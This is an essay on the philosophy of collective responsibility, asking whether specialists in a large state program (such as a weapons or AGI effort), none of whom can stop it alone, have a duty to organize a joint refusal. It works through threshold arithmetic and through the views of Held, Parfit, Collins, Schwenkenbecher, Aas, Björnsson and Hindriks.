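# The duty to organize: what dispersed contributors owe when none of them can stop a program alone

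## Why can no single contributor stop a large program?

Some philosophers think that people who could prevent a serious harm together but not separately have a moral duty to organize, meaning that each should help build a group that can act, by approaching colleagues, founding an association, or agreeing on the terms of a joint refusal. The debate goes back at least to 1970, when, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, Virginia Held argued that passers-by at an accident can be responsible for failing to organize a rescue. The same problem arises on a larger scale in state technology programs. A government that wants a nuclear weapon, or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), depends on many specialists, and usually none of them could stop the work by walking out.

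A contributor is anyone whose skilled work helps a large program along, whether or not they direct it. Contributors who have no shared way of making decisions are an unorganized group. A union, a professional society or a state is a collective because it has a procedure for deciding and acting as one body. Philosophers dispute whether an unorganized group can itself have duties, but the puzzle about the single contributor arises before that dispute is settled, and much of it is arithmetic.

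### Margins and replacements

Suppose a state program whose success would do great harm employs 200 specialists and needs at least 150 of them, in any combination, to stay on schedule. The threshold, meaning the smallest number of refusals that would stop or seriously delay the program, is 51, because that would leave only 149 specialists. While all 200 work, the program's progress is overdetermined, since more people contribute than it needs.

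Now take one of the 200 and hold fixed what the other 199 do.

| Others who refuse | Staff if she stays | Staff if she refuses | What her refusal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 199 | Nothing; the program is on schedule |
| 49 | 151 | 150 | Nothing; the program is on schedule |
| 50 | 150 | 149 | The schedule slips |
| 51 | 149 | 148 | Nothing; the program is already late |

Suppose a program has 200 contributors and stops only if at least 51 refuse to work on it. One contributor's refusal then matters only if exactly 50 others refuse. When nobody is refusing, no contributor can stop the program by refusing alone, but any 51 can stop it by refusing together. Both claims are true because the first holds everyone else's choices fixed, while the second holds fixed only the choices of people outside the 51. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) explained in *What We Together Do*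 that when I ask what I should do, what you do is part of my circumstances, but when I ask what we should do, it is not.

Real programs are less uniform than this one, and fewer refusals can stop them when skills are scarce. If only ten of the 200 contributors can carry out an essential step, and the step takes eight of them, three refusals among those ten are enough.

The number of contributors who must leave to stop a program rises with their replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given contributor left. If the sponsor can find 20 qualified replacements in time, the threshold in the example rises from 51 to 71. If it can find 150, all 200 specialists could leave and the program would still keep its schedule, so any group able to stop it would have to include people the sponsor has not yet hired.

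Nikhil Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses "pre-emption" for cases in which someone else would perform a similar action, with equivalent consequences, if a given person did not. He illustrates this with a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job in chemical weapons research, and he knows that another chemist will take it if he declines. George's work may have a large effect on the world, but his taking the job makes no difference to the outcome, because the other chemist would have had the same effect.

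A spare margin and a ready replacement both make a lone refusal futile, but an objection affects the two cases differently. A specialist can never be quite sure that she is not the 51st refuser, and a small chance of preventing a great harm is worth a good deal. Parfit (1984) made this argument for voting in *Reasons and Persons*. He put the chance that a voter in a large marginal state would decide an American presidential election at about one in a hundred million. With two hundred million Americans to benefit, the expected benefit of voting exceeds the burden on the voter as long as the better candidate's victory would benefit the average American by more than half that burden.

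In the 200-person program, the result depends heavily on how willing the others are to refuse. If each of the other 199 refused independently with a probability of one in four, the chance that exactly 50 would refuse, so that one more refusal would stop the program, is about one in fifteen. That is enough to matter when the harm is great. With a probability of one in ten, the chance falls to about one in two billion. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports a related argument by the philosopher Mark Budolfson that someone who learns about the buffers in a system can be far more confident of being nowhere near the threshold than raw averages would suggest. A specialist who knows about the 50-person margin, and knows of no colleague inclined to refuse, is in that position.

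The objection has no force if George is certain to be replaced. As Venkatesh points out, someone will hold the job either way, so George's taking it makes no expected difference. Venkatesh allows that George might not be sure a rival would take the job, but adds that the rival might also pursue more dangerous research than George would, and that the two possibilities could cancel out.

### Parfit on sets of acts

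Parfit gave another reply in *Reasons and Persons*, one that does not rely on chances. He listed five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. One is the assumption that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. He described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made any difference to whether the man died. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm others. The 200 specialists resemble the shooters, though the program has more contributors to spare. No one's work is necessary for the harm, but together they produce it, so on this view each may be acting wrongly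 by working.

It is hard to say who belongs to the set. Parfit's test picks out the smallest group whose members would have averted the harm by all acting otherwise. It must be the smallest group to exclude bystanders, since the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and nobody wants to count Astaire among the killers. The test gives one clear answer for the two gunmen but far too many for the program, because any 51 of the 200 people satisfy it, and there are more than 10^48 such groups.

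Parfit saw the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to lift miners out of a flooding shaft, though four would have been enough. He argued that someone who believes that a group doing good is already too large, or would be if they joined, has no moral reason to join it. This seems sensible for refusals, since a specialist who knows that 51 colleagues have already refused need not refuse in order to stop the program. But it fits poorly with the case of the two gunmen. If being superfluous cancels the reason to help, it should presumably cancel the objection to harming as well. The philosopher Björn Petersson notes that Eggleston has written on a possible inconsistency in Parfit's treatment of participation. Petersson also argues that if a person can belong to the set without making any marginal contribution to the harm, some other feature must determine who belongs,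 and it is not obvious what that feature is.

Parfit gave up the argument in the 1988 draft, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. He distinguished what is wrong in light of all the facts from what is wrong given what the agent had reason to believe. In light of all the facts, the gunmen acted wrongly together, although neither did so individually. Each still acted wrongly in the ordinary sense if he did not know about the other, because he had every reason to think that his shot would kill.

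Parfit compared people who know that the outcome is overdetermined to people standing in a flat valley on a contour map, where higher ground represents better outcomes. Nobody can climb by moving alone, but several people moving together could. If moving alone has no downside, the slightest chance that enough others will move is reason to move. If it requires a sacrifice that would be pointless without the others, they face a coordination problem, and the right choice depends on what each can predict about the rest. The 200-person program is a problem of this second kind, because a specialist who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps a career. The draft is unfinished, and Parfit marked most of his discussion of overdetermination as very rough, but his change of mind matters here because it shifts the emphasis from membership in a harmful set to what people can expect of one another.

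Other critics doubt that a lone refusal has any point when the others are certain to go ahead. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), another blog post, calls attempts to "cooperate" with people who will never listen delusional, and blames those people rather than a moral theory that excuses the lone dissenter. That seems right about a specialist among 199 determined colleagues, but less convincing about 200 people who all think the program harmful and who each stay because the others are staying. The post itself treats that kind of case differently, saying that a moral theory is open to complaint when people who all follow it successfully still do harm together.

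In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Julia Nefsky (2023) asks whether taking part in a group's project can by itself supply a reason to act. She is responding to a later theory, by Wieland and van Oeveren, on which contributing to the relevant total is enough. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, with or without the quarter, so the third passer-by has no moral reason to put it in merely to count as a participant. Nefsky infers that an account of what individuals should do in such cases must show how the individual act could help. She thinks an act can help without tipping the outcome by itself, since it may make progress toward a change that no single act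 brings about. On her view, then, a refusal that might be among the first of 51 differs from a refusal that could never become one of 51.

### Taking part, blame, and organizing others

A specialist in the program faces at least three moral questions: whether she may take part, whether she is to blame for the result, and whether she must help organize her colleagues. Answering one does not settle the others.

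Like George, the specialist faces the question of whether she may take part. Parfit's claim about sets of acts bears most directly on this question, which Nefsky separates from the problem of preventing avoidable harm. Many people think that George has strong reason to decline the job even if the weapons research will go ahead regardless. To explain that reason, we have to say why one should not be a cause of an inevitable harm. Whatever the explanation is, the specialist can act on that reason by herself, by resigning or never joining.

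Blame concerns harm that has already happened. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) applied the phrase "the problem of many hands" to the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. In the worst case, several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them can be said to be responsible. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void.

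The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" threatens to leave a gap in responsibility in every large organization, because the people in organizations are often interchangeable. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse because the substitute who would have been responsible instead could use it too, and so could the next, until nobody is responsible. He therefore relaxes the usual test of causation, so that a person's act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. To be responsible, the person must also have acted without excusable ignorance or compulsion. A specialist who could not reasonably have known what her work was for may therefore escape blame even though the program needed work like hers.

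Neither question covers what she should do about the other 199 people. If she resigns quietly, the program continues with 199, or with 200 once the sponsor replaces her. An essay from the scientists' group Science for Peace makes the same objection to pledges to weigh a job's consequences before taking it, arguing that a scientist's responsibility is not merely to get somebody else's name attached to the work. Parfit's principle for coordination problems in general also applies here. It is not enough for someone to have done the best act open to them individually. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and if they could have persuaded that group to act, they ought to have done so.

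The duty to organize extends this thought. It can bind a specialist who has already resigned, and one who is blameless because she joined in ignorance. It may also bind one who stays, since she still sees her colleagues every day and is perhaps better placed to persuade them than someone who has left. Parfit's condition that she could have persuaded them matters a great deal, and how much anyone can ask of her depends partly on the chance that enough others would join.

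State programs combine these conditions more often than most kinds of work. They need many specialists, so one departure removes only a small part of the workforce. They also divide the work, and a person who sees only one component may know little about the program's purpose or who else has doubts. The sponsor has public money and can recruit from universities, companies and sometimes other countries, so workers are easy to replace, and the people whose refusal would matter include many who are not on the payroll. In the example with 150 available replacements, a refusal large enough to delay the program would need 201 people, at least one of whom the program has never employed.

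## Can people who are not organized have a duty together?

Although enough of the 200 specialists could stop a harmful program together, they have no vote, committee or spokesperson through which they could decide anything as a body. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position can have a duty together. Virginia Held argued that they can at least be responsible together in her 1970 paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*

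### Held's strangers

Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One of them pushes the smallest to the floor and beats and strangles him to death over five minutes while the other five look on. None of the five could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more together would very probably have succeeded without serious injury to themselves. Held thought we would consider the five morally responsible for failing to act as a group, although they had never met.

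In another of her cases, several people find a victim whom nobody can rescue alone. They argue about how to help, and the victim bleeds to death before they settle it. Unlike the subway passengers, the rescuers had no obvious thing to do, so it would be odd to blame them for failing to carry out one particular plan. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, quotes Held's conclusion that, in some cases, everyone in a random collection may be responsible for not turning it into an organized group, even though none of them is responsible for not taking the action that an organized group should have taken. The rescuers, for example, could have chosen one person to give instructions instead of continuing to argue.

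Held was writing about responsibility for what has already happened, whereas a duty concerns what someone should do next. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, argues that if we can blame a random collection of people for doing nothing, it must have had a duty to do something. That inference depends on what we mean by responsibility. Torbjörn Tännsjö compares the responsibility of groups to strict liability, which makes people legally answerable for damage they cause, whatever their intentions. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that strict liability exists to compensate victims and prevent harm, and that courts applying it set aside the question of fault. Strict liability might justify sanctions against a group, but it could not show that the group deserved them or had neglected a duty.

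In a 1990 paper, Larry May extended Held's idea to collective inaction in general. He wrote of "loosely structured" groups, and the fault of such a group may be that it never adopted a way of making decisions. In his 1992 book *Sharing Responsibility*, he distinguished putative groups, which have enough potential leaders to organize themselves, from random collections, which have too few. So for May, much depends on whether people could have organized, even if they had not begun to.

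Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that all the groups in Held's thought experiments already have at least an informal way of deciding, and discuss what they might do together. In 1991 David Copp made a related objection to May, who he thought should have conceded that a collective cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has the features needed to act collectively. Together, these objections are a problem for Held's defenders. If strangers can discuss a plan and settle on it, they are not really unorganized, and if they cannot, it is hard to see why we should blame them as a group. Bates's objection fits the arguing rescuers better than the subway passengers, who sit in silence. The passengers could easily have started talking, but that hardly seems to count as already having a way of deciding.

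Held also claimed that if a random collection is responsible for a failure, so is every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid doubts this. He imagines a passenger who calls the police, then turns to the others and asks who will help her stop the attack. They avoid her eyes. She has done all she could, so she seems to deserve no blame, not even a small share. Yet the group that failed includes her, since the others should have acted with her. Schmid concludes that the failure can belong to the passengers together, as long as they are jointly aware of it as theirs, while the blame falls on those who refused.

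### Petersson's middle position

Petersson agrees that a group must be capable of agency before we can hold it responsible, but he thinks that some loosely structured groups qualify. Suppose an injured person dies pinned under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If we looked only at causes, every pair of people who did not lift the girder would be equally involved in the death, wherever they were. Petersson therefore also considers how people were thinking, and counts a group's failure to act as a joint omission only if the members' own attitudes explain it. The members don't need an agreed procedure, only to have thought about what "we" could do and to have behaved as they did partly because of those thoughts.

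He tests this on three versions of the accident, in which you and I are the only people who know about it.

- We had no means of communicating. We could have saved the person by acting together, but we could not coordinate, so nobody is to blame.
- One or both of us refused to consider what we could do together. Whoever refused is individually responsible for the consequences.
- We both considered it and agreed that a sudden simultaneous pull would work, but we could not agree whether to pull on "three" or on "ten", and the person died while we argued. Here the group itself may be responsible.

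The same test applies to a whole country that fails to overthrow a dictator. Petersson supposes that some of its people are shepherds who know nothing about how society works or what organizing could achieve, and it would be absurd to blame them for not organizing. People with leadership skills who could have persuaded others but did not are responsible as individuals, and some subgroups may be responsible collectively. The population as a whole is probably not collectively responsible, because it has no shared attitude toward revolution.

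On this position, oddly, the specialists may be collectively responsible for what the program does if they discussed a joint refusal and gave up after quarrelling over the terms, but not if they carefully avoided the subject. Petersson can reply that avoiding the subject is itself a fault, for which each person is individually responsible. That reply works for people who avoid the question deliberately. It is less clear what he should say about people who never thought of it, although someone had given them every reason to ask.

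### The agency argument

Other philosophers think that shared attitudes are not enough. Their case against group duties, the agency argument, has five steps.

1. Only agents can have duties.
2. A group is an agent only if its members share a procedure for making decisions.
3. An unorganized group has no such procedure.
4. So an unorganized group has no duties.
5. So whatever duties its members have are separate duties, each belonging to one person.

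Premise 1 is attractive because a duty requires its holder to do something, and it seems pointless to require anything of something that cannot act. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Joint Moral Duties*, states it together with the principle that an agent has a duty only if it can fulfill it. Bates in effect denied that premise 3 was true of Held's examples, but this is no objection to the argument, because he thought Held had not described unorganized groups.

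Holly Lawford-Smith and Stephanie Collins accept the conclusion. Lawford-Smith gives great weight to ability. One of her examples, which Aas (2015) discusses at length in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, is the German army under Hitler. There was so much mistrust that too few officers could signal their willingness to join a plot, and she infers that the army was unable to assassinate Hitler and therefore had no obligation to. The army had a procedure for making decisions, but its chain of command ran up to Hitler.

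Collins defends premise 2 in her 2019 book *Group Duties*, and Björnsson sets out her reasoning in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*. Someone who fulfils a duty, rather than merely happening to do what it requires, deserves moral credit, but only if what moved them matches what justifies the act. To be moved in that way, they must have made a decision. So whatever has duties must be able to make decisions. Collins adds that a group can do this only if its members have committed themselves, at least tacitly, to a procedure for deciding.

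The decision procedure can be very simple. Friends who talk until they agree have one, and so do several people who let one of them hand out tasks. Strangers can therefore become a collective in a few seconds, and on Collins's view they can then have duties as a group. Before they form a collective, she takes "the strangers on the beach ought to save the swimmer" to mean that each stranger ought to take steps toward the rescue that respond to the others, or at least show willingness to. Individuals also bear Collins's collectivization duty, which is to take steps toward forming a collective that can act, and Frank Hindriks's duty to join forces with others.

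### Duties that several people hold jointly

Schwenkenbecher accepts that unorganized groups are not agents and have no duties of their own, but she argues that their members can have duties jointly as well as separately. In one of her examples, a real case from 2011, a motorcyclist lay under a burning car after a collision, and passers-by tried to lift it off him. They failed at first because too few people were lifting, but eventually eight of them raised the car and saved his life. None of them had an individual duty to lift the car, since none of them could do it alone, and the group had no such duty because it was not an agent. Schwenkenbecher concludes that the passers-by had the duty jointly. She compares this to dancing, where two people do something together that neither could do alone, without forming a new agent.

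Several people can have a joint duty without forming a group agent. Schwenkenbecher adapts the principle that "ought" implies "can" to joint duties, so that several people jointly ought to do something only if they jointly can. A joint duty gives each person a duty to contribute, unless she has good reason to think that too few others will contribute or that enough people already are.

Schwenkenbecher argues that the simpler account, on which each passer-by had only an individual duty to cooperate, does not explain why anyone had to cooperate. Each person's duty to put her hands on the car depends on their being able to save the man together, so the joint duty seems more basic. She also thinks the simpler account misidentifies what they would have done wrong if everyone had walked away, since we could accuse them of not doing their part, but not of failing to save him.

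Another of her arguments is weaker. She says that nobody can have an individual duty to collaborate, because nobody controls whether others collaborate. But Collins asks each person only to take steps toward collaborating, and people can control whether they take those steps.

In a later paper, *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2019) discusses how people reason when only joint action would help. In one example, Hikers, a fallen tree has trapped a hiker in a remote area, and two other hikers can free him only by lifting the tree together. In another, Commuters, a man is stuck between a train and the platform, and dozens of people are present, more than are needed to tilt the train away from him.

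Each commuter might ask what her own push would add. As with a lone refusal, her push matters only if the others are exactly one short, which she cannot know. If every commuter reasons this way, they may all stand still and the man may die. Schwenkenbecher contrasts this with "we-reasoning", in which a person starts from the best thing the people present could do together and then works out her own part in it.

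Schwenkenbecher illustrates the difference with a game in which two players each choose A or B without consulting each other. If both choose A, each gets a large prize. If both choose B, each gets a small one, and if they differ they get nothing. A player who looks for the best reply to the other's choice learns only that she should match it, while a player who asks what the two of them should do picks A at once. Most people pick A, and Schwenkenbecher follows the economist Michael Bacharach in taking this as a sign that we often reason as members of a group.

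On her account, two or more people have a collective obligation when each of them, if conscientious, has reason to believe that something they could do only together is morally best, to count it among her options, and to work out her own part from it. None of them can have an overriding obligation or face an undue burden, and together they must be able to succeed.

The last two conditions matter a great deal for refusals. In the game with two prizes, a player who picks A while the other picks B does no worse than in any other mismatch. But a specialist who resigns while her colleagues stay loses her job, so the fact that people easily settle on A is little evidence of whether they would, or should, resign together.

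### Acting without a procedure

Sean Aas rejects premise 2, the claim that a group needs a shared procedure to be an agent. He agrees that only agents can act, and points out that we can either identify agents first and then ask what they can do, as Collins does, or find out which groups can act and conclude that those groups are agents.

Aas uses Collins's own example, in which people on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Suppose that each is willing to help if others will, but they run out of time while frantically discussing how to do it. Aas thinks we can correctly say that they tried to save the swimmer. Each person at most tried to help, because each knew that she could not reach the swimmer alone. So it was the group that tried to save the swimmer, and if a group can try, and would probably succeed if it did, it has the ability to act. Aas admits that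 the argument is only presumptive, since we may be confused when we talk this way, but he finds nothing in the usual theories of group agency to show that we are.

He ends by proposing a definition of when a group has an obligation to do something. It does if and only if each member has an obligation to be ready to do her part once she is sure enough that others will do theirs, and the group is likely enough to act if every member is ready in this way. To apply the definition, we ask whether enough members can become ready, whether they have sufficient reason to, and whether the group would then probably act. If too few people on the beach can swim, not enough of them can become ready. If sharks surround the swimmer, perhaps nobody has sufficient reason to be ready. If the people on the beach have no common language, they may all be ready and still fail to coordinate. The group has no obligation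 in any of these cases, but the lack of a standing procedure is never by itself the reason.

Another of Aas's examples fits poorly with this definition. He supposes that only Caligula's bodyguards can remove him, that no guard can kill him alone, and that spies prevent them from conspiring. Each guard has good reason to think the others are decent but cannot be confident that they would join in. Aas thinks the guards as a group have an obligation to kill Caligula, though no individual guard has an obligation to start. But if the guards cannot communicate and each waits until he is sure of the others, Caligula would live even if all of them were ready to act. The second condition then fails, so the group has no obligation, unless guards who tried together would find some way to begin. People on a secret program may be in a similar position.

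Björnsson challenges the reasoning behind premise 2. He imagines a destitute woman, Fara, who finds a stranger's wallet on the seat next to her and returns it without ever considering keeping it. She fulfilled her duty not to take the money and deserves credit for it, but she made no decision in any ordinary sense. If Collins means "decision" so loosely that Fara made one, then a human chain may decide too, when one person starts wading out and each of the others joins her neighbor.

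Björnsson also doubts that a procedure is what enables a group to decide. Some parliamentary procedures take years and require a proposal to be confirmed both before and after an election, while strangers on a beach can agree on a rescue in moments. Collins could say that a procedure makes the result more reliable. Björnsson answers that people without a procedure can be just as reliable when everyone sees what the group must do and nothing prevents them from coordinating.

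On Björnsson's account, an unorganized group is obligated to do something if doing it is morally important and it would come about in a normal way if the members cared as much as morality can demand of them. Caring here includes noticing what affects the outcome and trying to improve it. Björnsson leaves open the possibility that only unified agents have the most basic duties. In that case, the duties of unorganized groups would derive from demands on their members, and he would accept premise 1 for basic duties but not for all duties.

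Bill Wringe challenges premise 1 more directly. Schwenkenbecher (2013) reports that he separates the addressee of an obligation from its subject, which she takes to be the entity that discharges it. People can then be the addressees of an obligation that only a collective could discharge. Wringe applies this to global poverty. He thinks everyone on earth together has a duty to see that everyone's subsistence rights are respected. Schwenkenbecher rejects this global duty because the world's population cannot act jointly.

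Aas quotes a different suggestion from Wringe, that groups count as agents because they have moral obligations. Aas considers this too permissive, since we could no longer object to an alleged group duty by showing that the group cannot fulfil it. His objection seems right. "All physicists ought to prevent the next weapon" may express a sound wish, but if the claim doesn't depend on what physicists can do, it gives none of them any guidance.

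### What the dispute changes in practice

The two sides give similar advice on most questions about what to do next. A specialist should find out whether her colleagues share her doubts, tell them what she would be willing to do, and do her part if enough others will do theirs. Schwenkenbecher derives this advice from a joint duty and Collins from the importance of what the group could achieve, but the specialist can follow it without choosing between them.

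They differ more about what went wrong if nobody acts. According to the agency argument, we can accuse each specialist of not approaching the others, but nobody failed in a duty to stop the program, because nobody had one. That sounds too mild if the program has caused a catastrophe. Defenders of the argument can answer that failing to approach one's colleagues is a grave wrong when so much depends on it. This answer seems adequate for judging individuals, but it does not capture the complaint outsiders might make that the specialists together let it happen.

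Collins's reading of group duties also seems to leave some of them out. Björnsson describes a small ferry that would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways in step. The passengers plausibly have a duty together not to capsize it. But they are all sitting quietly and have no need to coordinate, so the duty cannot consist of duties to take steps or to show willingness. The case matters for the specialists because, unlike Held's bystanders, they are helping to cause the harm. Someone who prefers individual duties might say that each passenger should not join any movement that would tip the boat, but that does not help with the specialists, who are already contributing to the harm and cannot stop it by quitting alone.

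Group duties may also last longer than individual ones. Wringe observes that a collective obligation can stay the same while the people who must contribute to it change. This could matter in a program that replaces a third of its staff over two years. If the duty belongs to whoever works on the program, newcomers take on a share when they arrive. If there are only individual duties, each newcomer's duty has to arise from her own circumstances, though in most cases it probably would.

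The choice also affects which question a person asks first when deciding what to do. A specialist who asks only what her own refusal would change will often find, as in the earlier arithmetic, that it would change nothing. If she asks what the 200 could do, she has a reason to look for the other 50. Individualists can recommend the same question, as Collins nearly does with duties to take steps, but people who think of the duty as shared are perhaps more likely to ask it.

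### Two groups of specialists

Suppose the program has a staff of 200 people who know one another's work and meet every day. Their whole profession includes several thousand people with the same skills, who work at universities and companies in several countries. Most of them have never met, and few know who else would take a job on the program if offered one.

The staff are partly organized. The program has managers and a chain of command, so it can decide and act as one body, and so can the state that runs it. But this decision procedure belongs to the sponsor and exists to get the work done. It gives the staff no way to decide together to refuse, just as the chain of command gave German officers no way to decide against Hitler. Premise 3 is therefore true of the staff when it comes to refusing.

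Commuters suggests that the duty would belong to all 200 specialists, even though many different sets of them could fulfil it. We can say that the people on the platform ought to tilt the train without picking out a particular set of them. Likewise, the duty would require the 200 to see to it that enough of them refuse.

| View | The 200 staff | The scattered profession |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Responsible together if it is obvious what to do; if not, perhaps for failing to organize | Doubtful, since the need to act is not obvious to everyone |
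| Petersson | Responsible as a group only if they have considered what they could do together | Not responsible as a whole; people who could have started something may be |
| Collins and Lawford-Smith | No group duty until they have a way of deciding | No group duty until they have a way of deciding |
| Schwenkenbecher | A joint duty, if the aim is clear and the cost bearable | No joint duty while members are unaware of one another |
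| Aas | A group obligation, if general readiness would probably lead to a refusal | None, unless they have some way to turn readiness into action |
| Björnsson | A group obligation, if a refusal would follow from their caring enough | Possible, if caring enough would lead them to find one another |
| Wringe | An obligation may fall on them | An obligation may fall on them, organized or not |

Schwenkenbecher limits joint duties to situations where there is a concrete aim and an identifiable group, it is fairly obvious what each person must do, and nobody has to make a disproportionate sacrifice. Lifting a car meets these conditions. Refusing to work on a weapon often does not, because colleagues may honestly disagree about whether the program is harmful, and refusing may end a career. She says people in such cases may need to form a proper collective first.

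Aas's questions lead to a similar result. The 200 can surely become ready to refuse, and daily contact makes it fairly easy to turn readiness into action. The hard question is whether each has sufficient reason to be ready, given what she would lose by refusing. That question is easier for someone who thinks the program will kill a great many people than for someone who thinks it may be slightly unwise.

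The scattered profession lacks something more basic, the ability to act together. Schwenkenbecher remarks that a psychologist in China and a dairy farmer in the south of France cannot act together if neither knows the other exists. Members of one profession are better off, because they read the same journals and some attend the same conferences. She also notes that a group's ability to act jointly comes in degrees and can change over time. A profession with no joint duty this year might have one next year because someone has compiled a mailing list.

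When the sponsor has 150 replacements ready, the staff could act together but could not stop the program, so philosophers who tie duties to abilities cannot say that the staff have a duty to stop it. The wider profession could stop it if enough members refused, but they have no way to act together yet. On those views, a joint duty to stop the program may belong to nobody, even though there are enough people to stop it.

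Schwenkenbecher thinks that when people who could help lack a joint duty, each should still either try to create the conditions for acting together or do whatever else she can to help. In a scattered profession, the people best placed to put their colleagues in touch with one another may therefore have a duty to do so before the profession has any duty at all.

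## What must each person do before there is an organization?

Both sides in the dispute about group duties would tell a worried specialist to talk to her colleagues. She may still wonder whether one conversation is enough, whether she can wait for somebody else to begin, and what she owes if nobody joins her. Stephanie Collins and Frank Hindriks each describe a duty that individuals have before any organization exists, and their answers to these questions partly differ.

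### Collins's collectivization duty

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins starts from the agency argument and the principle that duties require ability. She then considers cases in which only a collective could do something morally desirable and no such collective exists. The unorganized group is not an agent and no individual could do it alone, so nobody seems to have a duty to do it.

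Collins's solution separates two duties that arise at different times. Individuals first have collectivization duties, and once they have formed a collective, it has a duty to do what only it can do. At each stage, the duty belongs to someone able to fulfill it.

Kahn (2018), in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, quotes Collins's account of the individual duty, which is to "perform responsive actions with a view to there being a collective" that can reliably deal with the problem. Under the definition Björnsson cites from Collins's 2019 book, one person is responsive to another when she acts on him with a view to his responding to reasons or duties that she believes he has. A responsive step therefore always involves someone else. A specialist takes one by showing a colleague an assessment of the harm the program would do, but not by resigning without telling anyone why,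 even though resigning may be a much greater sacrifice. Threatening a colleague probably would not count, since a threat gives him a new reason to join instead of helping him act on the reasons he already has.

The word "reliably" also matters. If 51 of the 200 specialists walk out on the same morning, the program stops, but a month later the sponsor may have hired replacements or persuaded a few of the 51 to return. A group that can meet again and decide how to respond is better able to keep the program stopped than a crowd that acted together once.

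Kahn summarizes the 2013 duty as arising when an urgent moral task needs doing and no existing agent is capable of it. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, and Björnsson report the conditions in Collins's 2019 book, which come to roughly the following:

- The outcome is morally important.
- The people concerned are able to produce it together, or to form a collective that will.
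- They would in fact produce it if each of them did what the duty requires.
- No other group will produce it in a better way.

The condition about other groups matters a good deal in a state program, because a legislature could usually stop the program more cleanly than its staff could, by cutting off the money. Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, paraphrases the condition as requiring that no other group be better able to act. On that reading, the legislature's power to stop the program would excuse the specialists even if the legislature had no intention of using it. But Schwenkenbecher quotes the book as saying "if no other group will do so in a better way", which would excuse the specialists only if the legislature were going to act.

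Collins also defines when an unorganized group can produce an outcome. Each member must be able to contribute to it, and once enough members do, everyone must fall into a pattern of behavior that robustly secures it unless something interferes. The 200 specialists meet this definition if the sponsor has no replacements and a few refusals would lead the rest to refuse. They do not meet it if the sponsor has 150 replacements waiting, though they might still have a duty to organize with those replacements.

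Individuals still have duties after they form the collective. As Kahn explains the view, members must carry out the roles the collective gives them, monitor it, and press it to act if it neglects its task. Kahn adds that the founders must try to ensure that the collective violates no moral requirements and meets suitable standards of legitimacy.

### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

*The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of Collins's *Group Duties*, divides all groups into three kinds. A collective has a decision procedure that it operates more or less rationally and that can take moral considerations into account. One of her examples is the United Kingdom, whose Parliament, ministries and courts make decisions and give people roles in carrying them out, such as driving on the left. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members share a goal and are disposed to work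 together toward it. Conservatives in Britain and America are a coalition, if we mean everyone with certain values and not a political party. Any other collection of agents is a combination. The member states of the United Nations, considered apart from the UN itself, are a combination because each has its own aims.

Among groups, only collectives can have duties of their own. Members of coalitions and combinations instead have "coordination duties", which require each of them to respond to the others so that the outcome comes about or a collective forms. These duties are broader than the collectivization duty of 2013 because they do not always require an organization. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins says that people who share a moral goal and respond to one another can often manage without forming a collective.

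How a person should reason depends on which kind of group she belongs to. In a combination she should "I-reason", doing the best she can given what she believes the others will do. In a coalition she should "coalition-reason", presuming that the others will do their part in a joint pattern of action and then doing her own. In a collective she has a "membership duty" to use her role to try to get the group to do its duty. A specialist who I-reasons and expects 199 colleagues to keep working will conclude that refusing is pointless. But she can still try to persuade them, and Collins notes that I-reasoning often leads people to do this.

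Coalitions can also form around goals that have nothing to do with morality. Collins's example is the goal of living a comfortable life, which many people go on pursuing although they know about climate change and poverty. A member of such a coalition who wants to pursue a moral goal should presume that the others will continue as before, and should do the best she can given that. Collins concedes that this can lead to a strange result, in which every member reasons this way and nobody holds the old goal anymore, but everyone believes that everyone else does.

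This could easily happen in the program. Leaving aside the chain of command, the specialists are something like a coalition whose goal is to make the system work. If all 200 privately wanted the program stopped, Collins's rule would have each of them presume that the other 199 wanted it finished, and each might go on working. The rule avoids this outcome only if doing one's best on that presumption includes checking whether it is true, and the rule itself doesn't require anyone to check.

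### Hindriks's duty to join forces

The duty to join forces that Hindriks set out in 2019 has two stages, which a case devised by Björnsson illustrates. Three adults are on a beach when the wind starts to carry fifteen children on air mattresses out to sea. Each adult could swim out and save one child, but two adults together could drag a lifeboat to the water, row out and save all fifteen.

In the first stage, the adults have what Hindriks calls a lateral responsibility, which each has toward the others. Each must tell the others that she is willing to help and ask whether they are. Anyone she asks must agree if the rescue needs that person's help and is likely to succeed. In the second stage, those who have agreed launch the boat and pick up the children.

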